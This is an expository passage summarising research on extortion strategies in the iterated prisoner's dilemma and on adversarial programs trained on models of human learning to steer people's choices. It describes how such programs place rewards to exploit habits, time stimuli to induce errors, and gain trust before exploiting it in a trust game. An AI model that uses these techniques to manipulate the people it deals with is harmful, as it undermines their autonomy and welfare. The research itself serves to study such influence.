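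Press and Dyson advise an extortioner facing an evolutionary partner to keep the strategy in place and "go to lunch". A partner with a theory of mind needs more attention, because it may be holding out for a better offer. But holding out works only if the extortioner is willing to change, so commitment to the strategy matters at least as much as understanding the partner. The extortioner does not need to predict any individual's moves, and a person could use the same rule against a program that learns only from its own score.

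### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested such rules on 60 biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs without knowing it was a program. Two programs were extortionate, with multiples of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They took a larger share of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff, so they could not earn more on average than their partners.

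| Program | Students | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned about 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students averaged about €0.13 per round against strong extortion and €0.28 against strong generosity, excluding the €10 they received for attending.

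Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortionate ones rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance. By the end, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all.

This refusal cost both sides money. Against strong extortion, a 10% reduction in a student's cooperation was associated with a loss of €0.011 per round for the student and €0.029 for the program. Hilbe and colleagues describe this as costly punishment and note that the ratio of the losses, about 2.6, is typical of experiments in which people pay to fine each other. In this game, however, the program's rule largely determines the ratio. If the rule forces the program's surplus to be three times the student's, the program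 loses about three times as much when the student's earnings fall, whatever the student's motive.

The students may have had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the participants also said that equality had influenced their decisions. But students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who copies the other side will cooperate less with an extortioner, even without noticing that the overall division is unfair.

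Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play against the strong versions of the two programs. To test the effects of the time available and of people's beliefs about their opponent, they varied the length of the game and told only half of the students that they were playing a computer.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
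|---|---|---|
| **Students not told** | Generous program earned more | Generous program earned more |
| **Students told** | No clear difference | Extortionate program earned more |

In the long games with informed students, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated with both at similar rates, 68% and 65%. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13 points, slightly more than the 3 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

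The forced relationship between the payoffs implies that students averaged about 1.65 points per round against the extortioner, compared with 2.75 against the generous program. Zhijian Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Refusing to give in puts pressure on someone who might respond, and a student may reasonably have doubted that a computer would, so giving in does not show that these students lacked a theory of mind.

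Experiments in which people extorted their partners have had mixed results. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned more than their partners but less than generous players did, unless the researchers added a €10 bonus. Their partners often defected in return, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Extortion was more profitable in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where some players had more power than their partners. Powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, and their partners earned 16.1. When the powerful player did not extort, both earned 22.1 cents.

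*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people do try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. Together, these experiments suggest that extortion works when the victim has little hope of changing the other side's behaviour and enough time to learn that resisting brings no benefit.

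### Training an adversary on a model of people

An extortioner uses the same rule on everyone. A program can instead learn from data how people react to rewards and plan a sequence of them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such programs as follows:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. This network is the learner model.
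2. They trained a second program, the adversary, against the learner model. The adversary chose what the simulated person would see or receive, and earned a reward when the simulated person did what the researchers had set as the target.
3. They tested the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the learner model followed each person's choices, and the adversary used its summary of them to decide what to do next.

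The researchers needed the learner model because training takes far more trials than they could collect from people. Its design came from *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), which used similar networks to study decisions by people with depression or bipolar disorder and by healthy volunteers.

In each trial, a person chose the left or right square and then saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary tried to make people choose one side, the target, more often. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the task, and it decided where to put them before each choice. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the competition that supplied the task and the training data from 484 people.

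The 157 new participants chose the target side 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary had achieved 76% against the learner model. In simulations, it assigned rewards to the target side when the learner was likely to choose that side, and to the other side when the learner was unlikely to find them. If someone is 90% likely to choose the target in each of 25 trials, the adversary can assign all 25 of the other side's rewards to those trials, and the person will find only 2.5 of them on average.

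Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other side and getting no reward. The adversary placed a reward on the other side just after they had left it. Switching back after a loss is close to the lose-shift habit in rock-paper-scissors, but here the adversary used it to control what the person learned.

The experiment measured influence over participants' choices, not profit at their expense. Steering did not necessarily cost them money, because always choosing either side would have earned 25 rewards.

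In simulations, an adversary's success depended on which model of the learner it was trained against. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, got Q-learning programs to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model of people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained against the model of people got Q-learning programs to choose the target only 55% of the time.

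In 350 quick trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common "go" shape and do nothing when they saw a rare "no-go" shape. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the person. It put more of the no-go shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 participants who saw this order averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. This increase of about 23% is very unlikely to be due to chance, though Dezfouli and colleagues call it modest.

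**Trusting a partner.** In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which decided what share to return. For example, if the person invested 10, the adversary received 30. It could then return 10, leaving both with 20, or keep all 30, leaving the person with 10.

Repaying well encourages larger investments later, so an adversary's earnings depend on when it stops. The version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a program that chose its repayments at random. The same method can also serve fair aims. A version trained to make the two sides' total earnings equal played 155 people and produced a smaller gap than either of the other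 programs.

Random repayment is an easy standard to beat. Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare their adversary with a simple rule, such as returning half of every investment for seven rounds and then nothing, which might also have done well. The trust experiment shows that a trained program can find a profitable way to gain people's trust and then exploit it, but it does not show that the program does this better than a dishonest person would.

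### Later tests and the step outside the laboratory

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports the results of the competition that supplied the two-square task. Teams designed reward schedules using either mathematical models of learning or general psychological principles, and a model-based schedule shifted choices the most. Technion UK (2025) reports that there were more than 3,000 participants and that the winning model was CATIE, but a competitor claims in *Behind RaCaS* that an entry called RaCaS won.

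Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary may push people into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, where the learner model has little data and may predict badly. They propose retraining the model on the data this produces and repeating the process. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) describes a related approach, in which 1,400 people each tried to predict a sequence with two possible outcomes. A program selected some of the sequence-generating rules adversarially and others at random, and the researchers trained networks on people's responses to each set. The aim was to build better models of people, which would also help anyone trying to steer them.

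A program would rarely have as much control outside the laboratory. Participants in the two-square task knew only what the adversary let them see about the options, and could not ask anyone else. They also had little reason to investigate, since a reward was worth one cent. A shopper can compare prices, read reviews or leave. The adversary's method also needs dozens of rewarded choices from the same person, but a seller may want to influence a choice that the shopper makes only once.

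Some services have long contact with the same people and control much of what they see. They may also be able to experiment on users, which would avoid the learner model's main limitation. Long contact may also favour extortion, which worked best in long games and might work even better on people who cannot change partners. These are reasons to test steering in such settings, which the experiments here did not do. CSIRO, the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, makes a similarly general point in *AIs influence on human decision making*, that organisations should understand what these technologies can and cannot do.

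The theory is not generally reassuring either. A seller and a customer can both gain from a sale, so their dealings are not zero-sum, and a customer with no regret in the technical sense could still have done much better. But the theory assumes that the learner keeps following a known algorithm. The students who refused to cooperate with extortioners did not simply maximise their own earnings, and they might have behaved differently had they known they were playing a machine. A program that steers people therefore has to predict their motives and their beliefs about it, as well as their reactions to rewards. None of the three tasks in the 2020 study tested what people did once they knew that a program was trying to steer them.
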